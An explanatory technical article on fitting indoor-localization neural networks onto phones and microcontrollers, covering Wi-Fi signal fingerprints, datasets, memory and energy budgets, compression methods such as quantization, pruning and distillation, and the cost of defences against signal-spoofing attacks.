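# Small neural networks for indoor localization on phones and IoT devices, and what compression does to their resistance to attack

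## How a device finds its position from radio signals

Indoor localization is the task of working out where a person, phone or machine is inside a building. Satellite navigation does this outdoors, while indoors a device can measure signals from the building's existing radio transmitters, mostly Wi-Fi routers, and feed the measurements to a neural network that returns a position. Hospitals, museums, shopping malls and factories can all use such a network. It often has to run on the phone, wristband or sensor itself, where memory and battery are limited, so engineers compress it. Because the network's input arrives over the air, someone who alters the signals can make it report a false position, and a compressed network may be easier or harder to mislead than the original. Most of the evidence on how compression affects this comes from image recognition, so its relevance here depends on how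 localization differs from that task.

### From satellites to fingerprints

GPS needs a clear view of the sky (Gufran, Anandathirtha and Pasricha, 2024, *SENTINEL*). Its signals do not pass through walls well enough to be useful indoors, which is why indoor localization turned to Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and ultra-wideband radio (Gufran, 2025, *SPARK*).

One substitute is to measure the angle or travel time of signals from several transmitters and calculate where the resulting lines or circles cross. In *Indoor Positioning with Deep Learning for Mobile IoT Systems*, Wang (2022) writes that this geometric method requires the exact positions of the transmitters, closely synchronized clocks if it uses travel times, and an unobstructed path between transmitter and receiver. Modern buildings often block that path.

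Fingerprinting avoids all three requirements. A fingerprint is the list of signal readings taken at one place at one moment, and the method requires only that these lists differ from place to place. In the offline phase, someone walks through the building, records a few fingerprints at each of a set of known positions (the reference points), and labels them with the position. These labelled fingerprints train a network. In the online phase, a device in the building takes a new fingerprint, and the trained network estimates the device's position from it. Collecting fingerprints for training is slow manual work, so training sets in this field tend to be small.

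The usual reading is received signal strength (RSS), the power at which a device receives an access point, meaning a fixed transmitter such as a Wi-Fi router. The unit is dBm, and values run from about -100 (nothing received) to 0 (the strongest signal). Networks train better on numbers in a small fixed range, so Gufran, Tiku and Pasricha (2023), in *STELLAR*, rescale the readings to run from 0 to 1. The simplest way to do that is to add 100 and divide by 100. An invented fingerprint of five access points would look like this:

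| Access point | RSS (dBm) | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|
| A | -45 | 0.55 |
| B | -62 | 0.38 |
| C | -78 | 0.22 |
| D | -90 | 0.10 |
| E | -100 (not heard) | 0.00 |

The dBm scale is logarithmic, so a change of 10 units is a tenfold change in power, and so is a step of 0.1 in the right-hand column. The order of the list also matters, because the network distinguishes access points only by their place in it. Unlike a pixel in a photograph, each number in a fingerprint comes from one physical transmitter, so someone who controls one transmitter can change only that input without more equipment.

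### RSS and CSI

RSS gives one number per access point, while channel state information (CSI) is more detailed. A Wi-Fi channel is divided into many narrow frequency bands called subcarriers (64 in a 20 MHz channel). For each subcarrier, CSI records how much the signal has weakened (amplitude) and how far its wave has shifted (phase). A signal that bounces off a metal shelf takes a longer path than one that travels directly, which affects some subcarriers more than others. CSI records these differences, so it retains more information about the surroundings than RSS does.

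Wang puts the average error of RSS systems at around or under 10 m and says CSI could achieve far smaller errors. But most commercial equipment does not let software read CSI, whereas almost any device that can scan for Wi-Fi networks can record RSS. RSS is therefore more widely deployed. *Lessons from Deploying Learning-based CSI Localization on a Large-Scale ISAC Platform* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that RSS systems already locate millions of people across several cities, while CSI systems have stayed mostly in small controlled trials. The paper's own CSI system is an exception. It covers five floors with over 400 access points and had a median error of 2.17 m on a phone model left out of training. However, the access points take the measurements and a server computes the position, so the result is little evidence of what fits on a phone.

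Most earlier CSI datasets also cover only one or two buildings, according to *WiLoc* (2026), whose own dataset covers 16 buildings and 180 corridors. RSS remains the practical input for software on an ordinary phone.

### The network and its two kinds of answer

Descriptions of network compression and attacks often use the following terms. A layer is a group of units that all take in numbers from the previous layer and pass new numbers on. An activation is the number a unit passes on for a particular input. A weight is the factor by which a unit multiplies one of its incoming numbers. A parameter is any number that is adjusted during training and then stored; most parameters are weights. A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the network's error changes as one quantity changes slightly.

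Kouma and Masters (2025), in *Indoor Localization for Autonomous Robot Navigation*, built a network with only 5,322 parameters. Its three main layers have 20, 200 and 2 units. Each of the 200 middle units has 20 weights and one added constant, so that layer has 21 × 200 = 4,200 parameters. Training computes the gradient of the error with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to reduce the error. The same calculation, applied to the signal readings instead, shows which changes to a fingerprint would increase the error, and many attacks use this information.

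The last two units of this network output the robot's x and y coordinates. This is regression, and the estimated position can fall anywhere, including between reference points. A classification network instead has one output per reference point and selects the most probable one. Wang used classification in CHISEL, a network for phones that distinguishes 905 reference points.

The choice of output can greatly affect a network's size. CHISEL's last layer connects 128 units to 905 outputs. Calculated from the layer sizes in the thesis, it holds 116,745 of the network's 171,209 parameters, or about two thirds. Replacing the 905 outputs with two coordinates would reduce the layer to 258 parameters.

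The choice between classification and regression also affects how training penalizes mistakes. CHISEL's training objective depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct reference point, so it penalizes a wrong guess next door as much as an equally confident one in another building. A regression objective increases with the distance between the predicted and true positions. In testing, researchers can score both kinds of network by localization error, the distance in metres between the reported and true positions. For systems that only identify a room or floor, they report the percentage of correct answers instead.

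### Three meanings of "robust"

Almost every recent localization network claims to be robust, and the word covers three different things.

The first sense of "robust" is tolerance of changed surroundings. Gufran, Tiku and Pasricha measured the signal from one access point over eight months, using the same phone at the same spot. It went from -75 dBm on the first day to -69 after one month, -90 after four months and -100 (gone) after eight. Signals can change when furniture moves, crowds come and go, or technicians replace routers. *Automatic Radio Map Adaptation for Robust Localization with Dynamic Adversarial Learning* (2024) uses "robust" in this sense, for a method with a median error of 1.52 m after such changes. "Adversarial" in its title refers to a kind of learning in which one part of the network tries to tell old data from new while another part learns features that hide the difference.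 The paper does not involve an attacker.

"Robust" can also mean tolerant of new device models, whose differences the field calls device heterogeneity. In the *STELLAR* measurements, three phones with the same Qualcomm chipset, at the same place and time, measured one access point's signal at -47, -41 and -79 dBm. For a second access point, they measured -71, -90 and -80 dBm. The phone that reported the strongest signal for the first access point reported the weakest for the second, so a fixed correction per phone would not have helped. *Indoor Localization using Compact, Telemetry-Agnostic, Transfer-Learning Enabled Decoder-Only Transformer* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2025) mixes this meaning with the first, using "robust" to cover new environments, mixed hardware and missing access points.

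The third meaning is resistance to an attacker, or adversarial robustness. *Sec5GLoc* (2025), which concerns localization over 5G mobile signals, states it as an objective: find the network that minimizes the error under the worst change that the attacker's budget allows. In symbols, let f be the network, x the fingerprint, y the true position, d the error in metres and ε the largest change the attacker may make to each reading. What counts is then

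max d( f(x + δ), y ) over every change δ that stays within ε,

averaged over the fingerprints in the test. For the other two meanings there is no maximum. One simply averages d over whatever readings the next month or the next phone happens to produce.

Switching phones can change the signal readings more than a weak attack does. The gap of 38 dB between two of the phones above amounts to 0.38 on the scaled range, nearly four times the weakest attack that Gufran, Anandathirtha and Pasricha simulate. But an attacker, unlike a new phone, picks the changes that push the estimated position as far off as possible. In their tests under simulated attack, VITAL, an earlier Colorado State network built to cope with different phones, had the highest average error of all the networks, 3.5 times that of the best *SENTINEL* version. The group was testing its own new design against older ones, and the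 figure pools weak and strong attacks, so the exact ratio deserves little trust. The ranking still suggests that building a network to cope with different phones does not make it resistant to attack.

### The data behind the results

Much of the published work uses two sources of data. The older is *UJIIndoorLoc* (2014), from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Joaquín Torres-Sospedra and four colleagues assembled it from three buildings of Universitat Jaume I in Spain, which cover almost 110,000 square metres. More than 20 people with 25 Android devices recorded 19,937 training samples and 1,111 further samples that most researchers use as a test set. Every sample lists 520 access points, along with longitude, latitude, floor, building and other labels, so researchers can use the data for both classification and regression.

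A phone detected on average about 27 of the 520 access points per reference point, according to *Deep Learning Methods for Fingerprint-Based Indoor Positioning* (2022), so most of that list is empty. The dataset marks undetected access points with +100, which would look like a signal stronger than any real one if fed in unchanged. *IndoorGNN* (2023) fixes this in a typical way, by adding 104 to every real reading, since the weakest in the data is -104 dBm, and setting the undetected ones to 0.

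The test is fairly hard. *Low-effort place recognition with WiFi fingerprints using deep learning* (2016) notes that the test readings were taken four months after the training readings, and *Optimising TinyML with Quantization and Distillation of Transformer and Mamba Models* (Suwannaphong, Jovan and colleagues, 2024) adds that some may come from places absent from the training set. The first published baseline, which returned the position of the most similar stored fingerprint, had a mean error of 7.9 m. Wang reports 9.82 m for another nearest-neighbour method on the same data. Differences of a metre or two between papers may therefore reflect preparation and settings as much as the network. The phones are old, running Android 2.3 to 4.3, but *From Global to Local* (2026) still uses the dataset as one of its three tests.

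Colorado State University's data is smaller and denser. *STELLAR* uses fingerprints collected with six phones along two building paths, 64 m and 62 m long, with 160 and 218 access points and a reference point every metre. The group repeated the collection 16 times over eight months, and about 40 percent of the access points had disappeared in the later rounds. *SENTINEL* uses fingerprints from five buildings and eight devices. Both papers trained on five fingerprints per reference point from a single phone, or 320 fingerprints for the 64 m path, and tested on all the devices. *SENTINEL* also produced RSSRogueLoc, a set of readings taken while up to five real attacking transmitters were running.

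Errors on the two datasets can't be compared directly. A classifier trained on a 64 m path can only predict points on that path, so its error is at most about 63 m, while *UJIIndoorLoc* covers three large buildings. The Colorado State data is better for separating the effects of phone, month and attacker because it varies them deliberately, but it covers only corridors on one campus.

### What a wrong position costs

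In a museum or a shopping mall, a wrong position is mostly an annoyance. Wang cites earlier work in which an attacker who injects false Wi-Fi frames could send a user up to 50 m from the intended destination, which can mean the wrong wing of a large building.

Localization needs to be more accurate in care settings, where an error of a few metres can put a patient's estimated position in the wrong room. Suwannaphong and colleagues want localization to run on wearables so that staff can monitor elderly patients and people with cognitive impairments, keep them from wandering off, and reach them quickly in an emergency. Their data from four private homes suits this use because its labels are mostly rooms, with 4 to 11 classes per home.

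Kouma and Masters observe that a person given slightly wrong directions will notice and correct for them, but a robot will follow a wrong prediction and may crash and wreck expensive equipment. Wang gives the more serious example of ground robots that detect and contain radiation inside a nuclear plant. The researchers foresee these harms but have not recorded any. Kouma and Masters took readings every foot across 95 square feet of a university corridor, and even without an attacker, their robot got around corners only about half the time.

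## What phones and microcontrollers allow

A phone has gigabytes of working memory, but wearables and sensors usually run on a microcontroller, a low-power chip that combines a processor with memory, often well under 1 MB. A wristband may have only 64 kilobytes. Lenka and Chakraborty, in *On-Device Deep Learning for IoT-based Wireless Sensing Applications*, took a network that recognizes a person's activity from Wi-Fi signals and tried to fit it on twenty devices, from Arduino boards to Raspberry Pi computers. Only a quarter could host it unchanged. Heavy compression let it fit on more devices but cut its accuracy from 95 percent to about 50 percent.

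### Storage and working memory

Flash memory keeps its contents when the power is off, and it holds the program and the network's weights. RAM, the working memory, holds the numbers that change while the network runs, which are the fingerprint, the activations and the output. Suwannaphong and colleagues list eight microcontrollers that would suit a wearable:

| RAM (KB) | Flash (KB) | Current while active (mA) |
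|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 512 | 2.11 |
| 64 | 128 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 256 | 4.0 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 10.5 |
| 512 | 2,048 | 10.1 |

The chips with 64 KB of RAM or less draw at most 4 mA, and the two larger ones draw over 10 mA. A 100 mAh battery would run the 64 KB chip that draws the least for about 104 hours non-stop, and the 512 KB chip for about 10 hours. The Bristol group therefore aims for networks below 64 KB.

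Eight chips are a small sample. The group's target is also stricter than it has to be, because it requires the whole network to fit in RAM, and some chips can leave the weights in flash. *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs* (Millar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an image-recognition network that took up 456 KB of flash but only 71 KB of RAM on an STM32H7A3ZI microcontroller.

### How much room a network needs

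The space the weights need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes. Networks normally train with 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each. After training, engineers often convert these to 8-bit integers, which take 1 byte each.

The network in *SENTINEL* (Gufran and colleagues) has 2,117,687 parameters, while the one in *SAFELOC* (Singampalli, Gufran and Pasricha, 2024) has 41,094. In the table below, a KiB is 1,024 bytes and a MiB is 1,024 KiB. A chip with "64 KB" of RAM has 64 KiB, or 65,536 bytes.

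| Parameters | At 32 bits | At 8 bits | 8-bit size as a multiple of 64 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,117,687 | 8,470,748 bytes (8.1 MiB) | 2,117,687 bytes (2.0 MiB) | 32 |
| 41,094 | 164,376 bytes (160 KiB) | 41,094 bytes (40 KiB) | 0.6 |

Even at 8 bits, the larger network would exceed the flash of the biggest chip in the Bristol list by about 20 KB, not counting the program itself. The smaller network fits in 64 KB of RAM at 8 bits and leaves about 24 KiB for everything else.

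The actual file is somewhat larger than this calculation gives, and the relative difference is greater for small networks. One uncompressed Bristol network has 10,588 parameters, which should take 41 KiB, but its file is 64 KB. Another has 2,565,148 parameters, which should take 10,020 KiB, and its file is 10,436 KB, about 4 percent more.

Activations also take up memory, and the layer with the most activations may have very few weights. *An Edge-based WiFi Fingerprinting Indoor Localization Using Convolutional Neural Network* (Kargar-Barzi, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) arranges the 520 readings of *UJIIndoorLoc*, plus nine zeros, as a 23 × 23 image. Its network is convolutional, meaning that it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The first layer has 16 filters, each with 3 × 3 weights and one added constant, for a total of 160 parameters. Its output is 21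 × 21 × 16 = 7,056 activations, which take 27.6 KiB at 32 bits or 6.9 KiB at 8 bits. The last layer has about 475,000 parameters but only 823 outputs.

While a layer runs, RAM has to hold both its input and its output. Lenka and Chakraborty found that the number of parameters in their convolutional networks hardly affected how much RAM the networks needed, but using 8-bit numbers reduced it by up to 72 percent. Their fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, needed only a few kilobytes of RAM.

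The software that runs the network also reserves RAM. Millar and colleagues compiled the same small network for several chips, and the reserved RAM ranged from 21 KB on the STM32H7A3ZI to 272 KB on an ESP32-S3. A network can therefore fit in flash but still not run, because the RAM can't hold both its largest layer and the software's buffers.

The choice of radio measurement also affects this budget. Unlike most phones, ESP32 microcontrollers let software read CSI. Mendez, Zennaro and colleagues (2024), in *On TinyML WiFi Fingerprinting-Based Indoor Localization*, compared CSI and RSS for networks meant for devices with little memory. CSI always gave better results, by a wide margin when the input was a series of measurements over time. But the series that Lenka and Chakraborty feed their networks has 100 CSI samples of 48 subcarriers, or 4,800 numbers. At 32 bits each, these take 18.8 KiB,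 compared with 2.0 KiB for the 520 RSS readings in a *UJIIndoorLoc* fingerprint.

### Speed, energy and response time

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiply-accumulate operations, in which the processor multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. A fully connected layer does this once per weight, but a convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, so it performs more operations than it has weights. The network of Kargar-Barzi and colleagues needs about 0.8 million of these operations per estimate, a figure calculated from its layer sizes.

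Kargar-Barzi and colleagues timed the network on a Redmi Note 8, an inexpensive phone with 4 GB of RAM. With 8-bit weights, it took up 0.5 MB and produced an estimate in 51 microseconds. Even the 8.1 MiB network above would occupy only 0.2 percent of the phone's RAM. *Secure, accurate, real-time, and heterogeneity-resilient indoor localization with smartphones* lists processor, memory and battery among a phone's limits. For networks of this size, the battery is the most likely of the three to matter, but Kargar-Barzi and colleagues did not measure energy use.

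Millar and colleagues did measure energy, on microcontrollers with and without a neural accelerator, a part of the chip that performs many multiply-accumulates at once. Their lightest network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It processes machine vibration data and needs 0.55 million multiply-accumulates, so it is close in scale to a small localization network. The image network in the last column needs 37.8 million. The energies below follow from their counts of runs per millijoule (mJ):

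| Chip | Neural accelerator | Autoencoder (mJ per run) | Image network (mJ per run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP MCXN947 | yes | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| MAX78000 | yes | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| STM32H7A3ZI | no | 0.29 | about 17 |
| ESP32-S3 | no | 3.1 | about 50 |

Both accelerators save a lot of energy on the image network. On the autoencoder, the MAX78000 uses only slightly less energy than the STM32H7A3ZI, which has no accelerator, so a designer with a small localization network may not need an accelerator.

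The NXP chip uses the least energy for both networks, although its accelerator has a nominal speed of 4.8 billion operations per second, compared with 30 billion for the MAX78000. The MAX78000 loses its speed advantage by moving data between memories. In one test, it spent 44.89 milliseconds moving data and 2.96 milliseconds running the network.

Response time is less of a problem. The NXP chip ran every network in under 30 milliseconds, and so did the MAX78000 when it used the faster of its two processors. The ESP32-S3 took between 7 and 536 milliseconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 75 cm in 536 milliseconds, which is small compared with typical localization errors.

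The MAX78000 also uses energy while idle, about 13 mJ per second with its faster processor active. Running the autoencoder once a second would add only 0.26 mJ per second. Shrinking the network further would therefore save little battery unless the chip could also sleep between estimates. None of these figures include the energy used to scan for Wi-Fi signals.

### Operations the chip does not support

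An accelerator supports only certain operations. The MAX78000's accelerator accepts only 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 two-dimensional filters. The NXP accelerator does not support softmax, the step that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. Unsupported operations run on the ordinary processor, where they can take longer than the rest of the network takes on the accelerator. In one test on the MAX78000, the accelerator took 2.62 milliseconds to run its part of the network, and the processor took 3.82 milliseconds to run the remaining step.

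An accelerator may also lack support for the number formats a compressed network uses. One of the Bristol group's compression methods stores most values as 8-bit integers but keeps extreme ones as 16-bit floating-point numbers. The NXP accelerator works only with 8-bit values, so it could not run such a network on its own.

Most of these accelerators are designed for convolutional networks. Millar and colleagues want future ones to support transformers, which weigh different parts of their input against each other. Transformers are one of the two types of network the Bristol group uses. Millar and colleagues built their test networks from operations that all the accelerators support, so a localization network with an unusual design may run more slowly than their results suggest.

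### On the device or on a server

The main argument for running the neural network on the device is privacy, since nobody else receives a record of where the person has been. Kargar-Barzi and colleagues add that using a server costs money, increases network traffic and delays each location estimate. Lenka and Chakraborty point out that sending sensor data also takes bandwidth from other users of the same Wi-Fi network.

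Suwannaphong and colleagues expect longer battery life too, because a device that calculates its own position can sleep while its wearer is in bed or out of the house. They have not yet measured this saving or run their networks on a physical microcontroller.

In their data from private homes, wristbands transmit Bluetooth signals five times a second, and Raspberry Pi receivers in the rooms measure the signal strength. Only the receivers therefore have the fingerprint. Running the network on the wristband would require the receivers to send the readings back, or the installers to reverse the roles so that fixed transmitters send and the wristband measures.

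A server is the better choice when the building's equipment already takes the measurements, as in the five-floor CSI system of Zhang and colleagues. A server also suits very large sites, because the Bristol networks that fit in 32 KB performed poorly on the three buildings of *UJIIndoorLoc*. When the signals in a building change, an operator can replace one network on a server more easily than thousands of copies on wristbands.

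Networks that run on a server can also be attacked. In *Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems* (2022), altered signals increased the error of an off-device network. Adversarial training, which means including altered inputs in the training data, made the network more resistant but less accurate when there was no attack. *Sec5GLoc* describes how an attacker may also extract information from a localization system by querying it repeatedly. Operators can limit the precision of the positions they return or add noise to them, but both make the service less useful.

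### What defences cost

The table below compares defences by how many passes, or runs of a network, each estimate needs, using the 41,094-parameter network. The energy column uses the MAX78000's figure for the autoencoder, which probably overstates the energy needed, since a fully connected network of this size does less than a tenth of the autoencoder's arithmetic. The ensemble of five and the 100 noisy passes are examples, and real systems may use other numbers.

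| Defence | Passes per estimate | Weights at 8 bits | Energy per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or adversarial training | 1 | 40 KiB | 0.26 mJ |
| Separate detection network of equal size | 2 | 80 KiB | 0.5 mJ |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 201 KiB | 1.3 mJ |
| 100 runs with random noise added | 100 | 40 KiB | 26 mJ |

Adversarial training adds no computation on the phone or microcontroller because the extra work happens before the network reaches the device. This makes it attractive for microcontrollers, regardless of its effect on accuracy.

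A detection network checks whether a fingerprint looks manipulated before the device uses the location estimate. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, in the hope that an attack will not work on all of them. Both need more than 64 KB if all the weights have to be in RAM. On a chip that can read weights from flash, the ensemble's 201 KiB would fit in 256 KB of flash but not in 128 KB, and the program also needs flash space.

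Singampalli and colleagues reject separate detection networks for this reason. *SAFELOC* protects a system in which many phones train a shared network and some of them may supply false data. The network's first layers, the encoder, compress the fingerprint. One branch then uses the compressed version to estimate the position, and another uses it to rebuild the original fingerprint. If the rebuilt fingerprint differs too much from the original, the phone treats the original as suspect and runs the rebuilt one through the same encoder. This second pass takes extra computation, but the phone doesn't have to store a second encoder.

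The noisy runs add small random changes to the fingerprint and combine the answers, so that the result depends less on any exact set of readings. They reuse the same weights and need no extra storage, but they take more time and energy. With one location estimate per second, 100 runs per estimate would use about twice as much energy as the MAX78000 uses when idle. If each run repeated even the shortest memory transfer that Millar and colleagues report for the chip, 8.84 milliseconds, the 100 runs would take at least 0.88 seconds.

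A phone has far more memory and processing power than a microcontroller. The network that Kargar-Barzi and colleagues timed would take about 5 milliseconds to run 100 times on the Redmi Note 8. Five 32-bit copies of the 2,117,687-parameter network would fill about 1 percent of the phone's RAM, but even one 8-bit copy is too large for the microcontrollers in the Bristol list.

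## How localization networks are made smaller

Designers can fit a localization network on a wearable by compressing a large network or choosing a design that needs few parameters. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, pruning removes weights or larger parts of the network, and distillation trains a small network to copy a large one. Designers often combine these methods and usually judge the result by its accuracy on ordinary signals, which does not show how compression affects adversarial robustness.

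### Quantization

To store a 32-bit number as an 8-bit integer, one divides the range of possible values into equal steps and records the nearest step. For integers that start at 0, Suwannaphong and colleagues give these formulas:

scale = (largest value − smallest value) / (largest integer − smallest integer)

zero-point = round( −smallest value / scale )

stored integer = round( value / scale + zero-point )

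The scale is the size of one step, and the zero-point is the integer that stands for 0. The device recovers the approximate value by subtracting the zero-point from the stored integer and multiplying the result by the scale.

RSS readings, for example, run from -100 to 0 dBm. Mapping them to 8-bit integers from 0 to 255 gives a scale of 100/255 ≈ 0.39 dB and a zero-point of 255. Dividing a reading of -67 dBm by the scale and adding the zero-point gives -170.85 + 255 = 84.15, which rounds to 84. Converting 84 back gives (84 − 255) × 100/255 ≈ -67.06 dBm. The phones in *UJIIndoorLoc* recorded whole numbers of dBm, and each one maps to a different 8-bit integer, so no information is lost.

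Using fewer bits makes the steps between levels coarser. Four bits give 16 levels, 6.7 dB apart, which is more than the shift of about 5 dB that reflections and obstacles can cause in a reading, according to Wang. Two bits give four levels, 33 dB apart, so every reading between about -83 and -50 dBm is rounded to -67 dBm.

The same formulas apply to the network's weights, but weights have no fixed range, so one extreme value can make the rest less precise. If all the weights in a layer lie between -0.5 and 0.5, an 8-bit step is 0.004. Adding a single weight of 8 increases the range to 8.5 and the step to 0.033, which leaves about 30 levels for the ordinary weights instead of 256. One remedy is to give each row or channel of weights its own scale. Another is to store extreme values with more bits, as the Bristol group did with LLM.int8(), a method borrowed from large language models.

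Engineers can quantize a network after training, which takes little work, but the weights then have no chance to adapt to the rounding. In quantization-aware training, the network computes its outputs with rounded numbers while it is still learning, so training can find weights that work well after rounding. The difficulty is that a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and training would stall. Wang dealt with this by using a straight-through estimator, which applies the rounding when the network computes its output but ignores it when training computes the gradient. (Flat slopes can also hide useful gradients from an attacker, which is one cause of gradient masking.)

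Developers can quantize only the weights or the activations as well. Quantizing only the weights shrinks the stored file, but the device converts them back before multiplying, so RAM still has to hold full-precision activations. Quantizing both saves RAM and lets the processor work with integers throughout, but it is riskier because activations change with every fingerprint and their exact range is unknown in advance.

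Static quantization fixes that range beforehand by running sample fingerprints through the network. Dynamic quantization calculates a new range for each input, which takes some extra computation but adapts to unusual readings. The Bristol group tried one method of each kind and applied both only to linear (fully connected) layers.

Each scale and zero-point also takes up space, usually 32 bits. This hardly matters in a large network, but in two of the four Bristol homes, quantizing the smallest network increased its file from 12 to 13 KB.

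### Pruning

Designers usually prune a network by ranking its weights by absolute value and setting the smallest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. At 25 percent sparsity, a quarter of the weights are zero. Designers can also rank whole filters, for example by the square root of the sum of their squared weights, and remove the lowest-ranked.

The two approaches affect speed differently. Setting individual weights to zero doesn't change the layer's shape, so an ordinary processor still multiplies by the zeros. Skipping them requires special hardware or software.

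Removing whole filters speeds up ordinary hardware because it makes the layer itself smaller. One convolutional layer in CHISEL, Wang's phone network, has 32 filters and 4,640 parameters. Removing eight of those filters would leave 3,480 parameters. The next layer would also shrink, from 9,248 parameters to 6,944, because it would receive fewer inputs. Each layer would need a quarter fewer multiply-accumulates.

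Single-weight pruning can save less storage than the sparsity suggests, because the file must also record which weights were removed. A simple scheme marks this with one extra bit per weight. At 25 percent sparsity, 16-bit weights then take an average of 13 bits each, and 8-bit weights take 7. 4-bit weights still take 4, so pruning them saves no storage.

Suwannaphong and colleagues decided against pruning for wearables because it often needs special hardware and may remove important connections. Pruning whole filters instead of single weights avoids the need for special hardware, so it is worth testing on their networks.

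### Distillation

Distillation starts with a large, accurate network, the teacher. A smaller network, the student, then trains on two goals at once, which are to match the true labels and to match the teacher's outputs. The Bristol group combines them as

L = α · L_S + (1 − α) · L_D

where L_S is the student's error against the true labels, L_D is its disagreement with the teacher, and α sets the balance. For one fingerprint, the disagreement is

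L_D = −Σ P_t · log P_s

summed over all the rooms, where P_t is the teacher's probability for a room and P_s is the student's.

Suppose the true room is the kitchen, and the teacher gives it 70 percent, the dining room 25 percent and the hall 5 percent, while the student gives them 50, 30 and 20 percent. With natural logarithms, L_D is 0.87. If L_S is the ordinary classification error, it is −log 0.5 = 0.69. The Bristol group found that α = 0.1 worked best, which gives a total of 0.1 × 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.87 = 0.85. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this total.

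A teacher's probabilities contain information that the labels lack. In this example, they show that the kitchen's signals resemble the dining room's much more than the hall's. But the last layer of the Bristol networks outputs only the chosen room, so the teacher's answer becomes 100 percent kitchen and the student learns little more than it would from the label. When the teacher is wrong, the student also copies the mistake. This may be one reason distillation had so little effect in the Bristol experiments. Suwannaphong and colleagues themselves point to the large difference in size between teacher and student, and to their use of only the teacher's final output. They suggest that also copying its intermediate layers might help.

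Some recent designs do without a large teacher. In self-distillation, a network learns from its own outputs, such as those from an earlier round of training. *Precise indoor localization using a lightweight 2D-CNN* (Rizwan, Ng and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth RSS. *Breaking the trade-off* (Rizwan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation within a single network to make a three-dimensional convolutional network practical on phones and edge devices. The third dimension lets the network track signal changes over time, but it normally adds a lot of memory and computation. The researchers aimed to handle natural signal fluctuation, not attacks.

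### Layers that need fewer weights

An ordinary convolutional filter looks at a small patch of every input channel at once. (A channel is one layer of the image, like the red layer of a photograph.) With M input channels, N filters and patches of k × k, each output position needs k² · M · N multiply-accumulates. Depthwise separable convolution splits the work. It first applies one small k × k filter to each channel separately, which takes k² · M operations, and then mixes the channels with N filters of size 1 × 1, which takes M · N. Dividing the new cost by the old one gives

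(k² · M + M · N) / (k² · M · N) = 1/N + 1/k²

For 64 filters of 3 × 3, this is 1/64 + 1/9 = 0.127, or about one eighth of the original computation. With more 3 × 3 filters, the figure approaches one ninth. The number of weights falls in the same proportion.

How much depthwise separable layers shrink a network depends on how many of its parameters are in convolutional layers. CHISEL's convolutional layers do about 87 percent of its multiply-accumulate operations but hold only 10 percent of its parameters, as calculated from the layer sizes. Replacing them with depthwise separable layers would therefore make CHISEL much faster but not much smaller.

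CHISEL's fully connected layers would need another method, such as low-rank factorization, which replaces one large table of weights with two smaller ones. The last layer has 128 × 905 = 115,840 weights. Factorizing it through 16 intermediate units would reduce that to 16 × (128 + 905) = 16,528, about a seventh as many. The Bristol group expects this method to work better on large networks than on small ones, because small networks have less redundancy to remove.

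For signals measured over time, Suwannaphong and colleagues also tried Mamba, which belongs to a family called state-space models. These models keep a short list of numbers, the state, and update it with each new measurement. In its simplest form, the update is

h(t) = A · h(t−1) + B · x(t), with output y(t) = C · h(t)

where x is the current measurement, h is the state, and A, B and C are tables of weights. Mamba makes parts of this update depend on the measurement itself, so the network can store an informative reading and let an uninformative one fade.

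A transformer compares every measurement in a series with every other. The Bristol windows last four seconds, with about five measurements per second, so a transformer makes about 20 × 20 = 400 comparisons, while Mamba makes about 20 updates, one per measurement. For windows this short, Mamba's bigger advantage is that it needs less storage. In the smallest home, the 8-unit Mamba network has 1,432 parameters and the 8-unit transformer has 2,812.

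(Networks can also save energy by stopping early on easy inputs, though an attacker can exploit that.)

### CHISEL on a phone

*CHISEL* (Wang, Tiku and Pasricha, 2021) was one of the first attempts to build compression into a localization network, and chapter 2 of Wang's thesis describes it in detail. Training starts with an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild fingerprints arranged as 24 × 24 images. A classifier then replaces the rebuilding half and learns to choose among the 905 reference points in *UJIIndoorLoc*, while the compressing half stays fixed.

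Wang tested number formats from 32 bits down to 2 and set 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the weights to zero by pruning both single weights and filters. Wang timed each version on a Samsung Galaxy S7 over 100 repetitions, including the time to turn a fingerprint into an image. The table shows the settings Wang discusses most closely, with errors and times calculated from the reported changes where necessary.

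| Setting | Mean error (m) | Size or inference time |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, no pruning | 6.95 | 801 kB, 5.82 ms |
| 4-bit weights, 25% pruned | 7.29 | 148 kB, 4.02 ms |
| 4-bit weights and activations, 50% pruned | 9.58 | about 2.8 ms |
| 2-bit weights and activations, 25% pruned | about 12.6 | 46 kB |
| 2-bit weights and activations, 75% pruned | about 21 | about 2.25 ms |

Wang recommends the version with 4-bit weights and 25 percent pruning, which cuts the size by 82 percent and adds only 0.34 m to the mean error. Pruning a quarter of the network had almost no effect on the error at 16 bits, but raised it more at very low precision, especially when the activations also had few bits. In every configuration, quantization-aware training gave a lower error than quantizing after training.

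Speed improved much less than size. The recommended version is 5.4 times smaller than the original but takes only 31 percent less time to run. The most aggressively compressed version takes 61 percent less time but triples the error.

The recommended version also suits a phone better than a microcontroller. It quantizes only the weights, so its activations stay at 32 bits. The first layer's output alone takes 24 × 24 × 16 × 4 = 36,864 bytes, more than half the RAM of a chip with 64 KB.

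It is not entirely clear which layers Wang quantized. The thesis mentions applying the quantizer to the convolutional layers, but the fully connected layers would take up over 400 kB at 32 bits, even after 25 percent pruning. A 148 kB file is possible only if those layers also shrank.

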